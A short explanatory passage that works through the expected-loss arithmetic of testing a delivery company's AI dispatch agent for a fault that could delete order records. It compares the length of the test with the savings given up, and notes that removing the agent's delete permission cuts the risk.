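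The delivery company can make the comparison for its dispatch agent in hours of work. Suppose a new version would save ten hours a week but has a 2% chance of a fault that makes it delete the order records, which would take 2,000 hours to rebuild. The expected loss is 40 hours. A one-week test that reliably exposes the fault is worth running because it forgoes only ten hours of savings, but a five-week test would forgo 50, which is more than the expected loss. Taking away the agent's permission to delete records would remove most of that risk on the first day.
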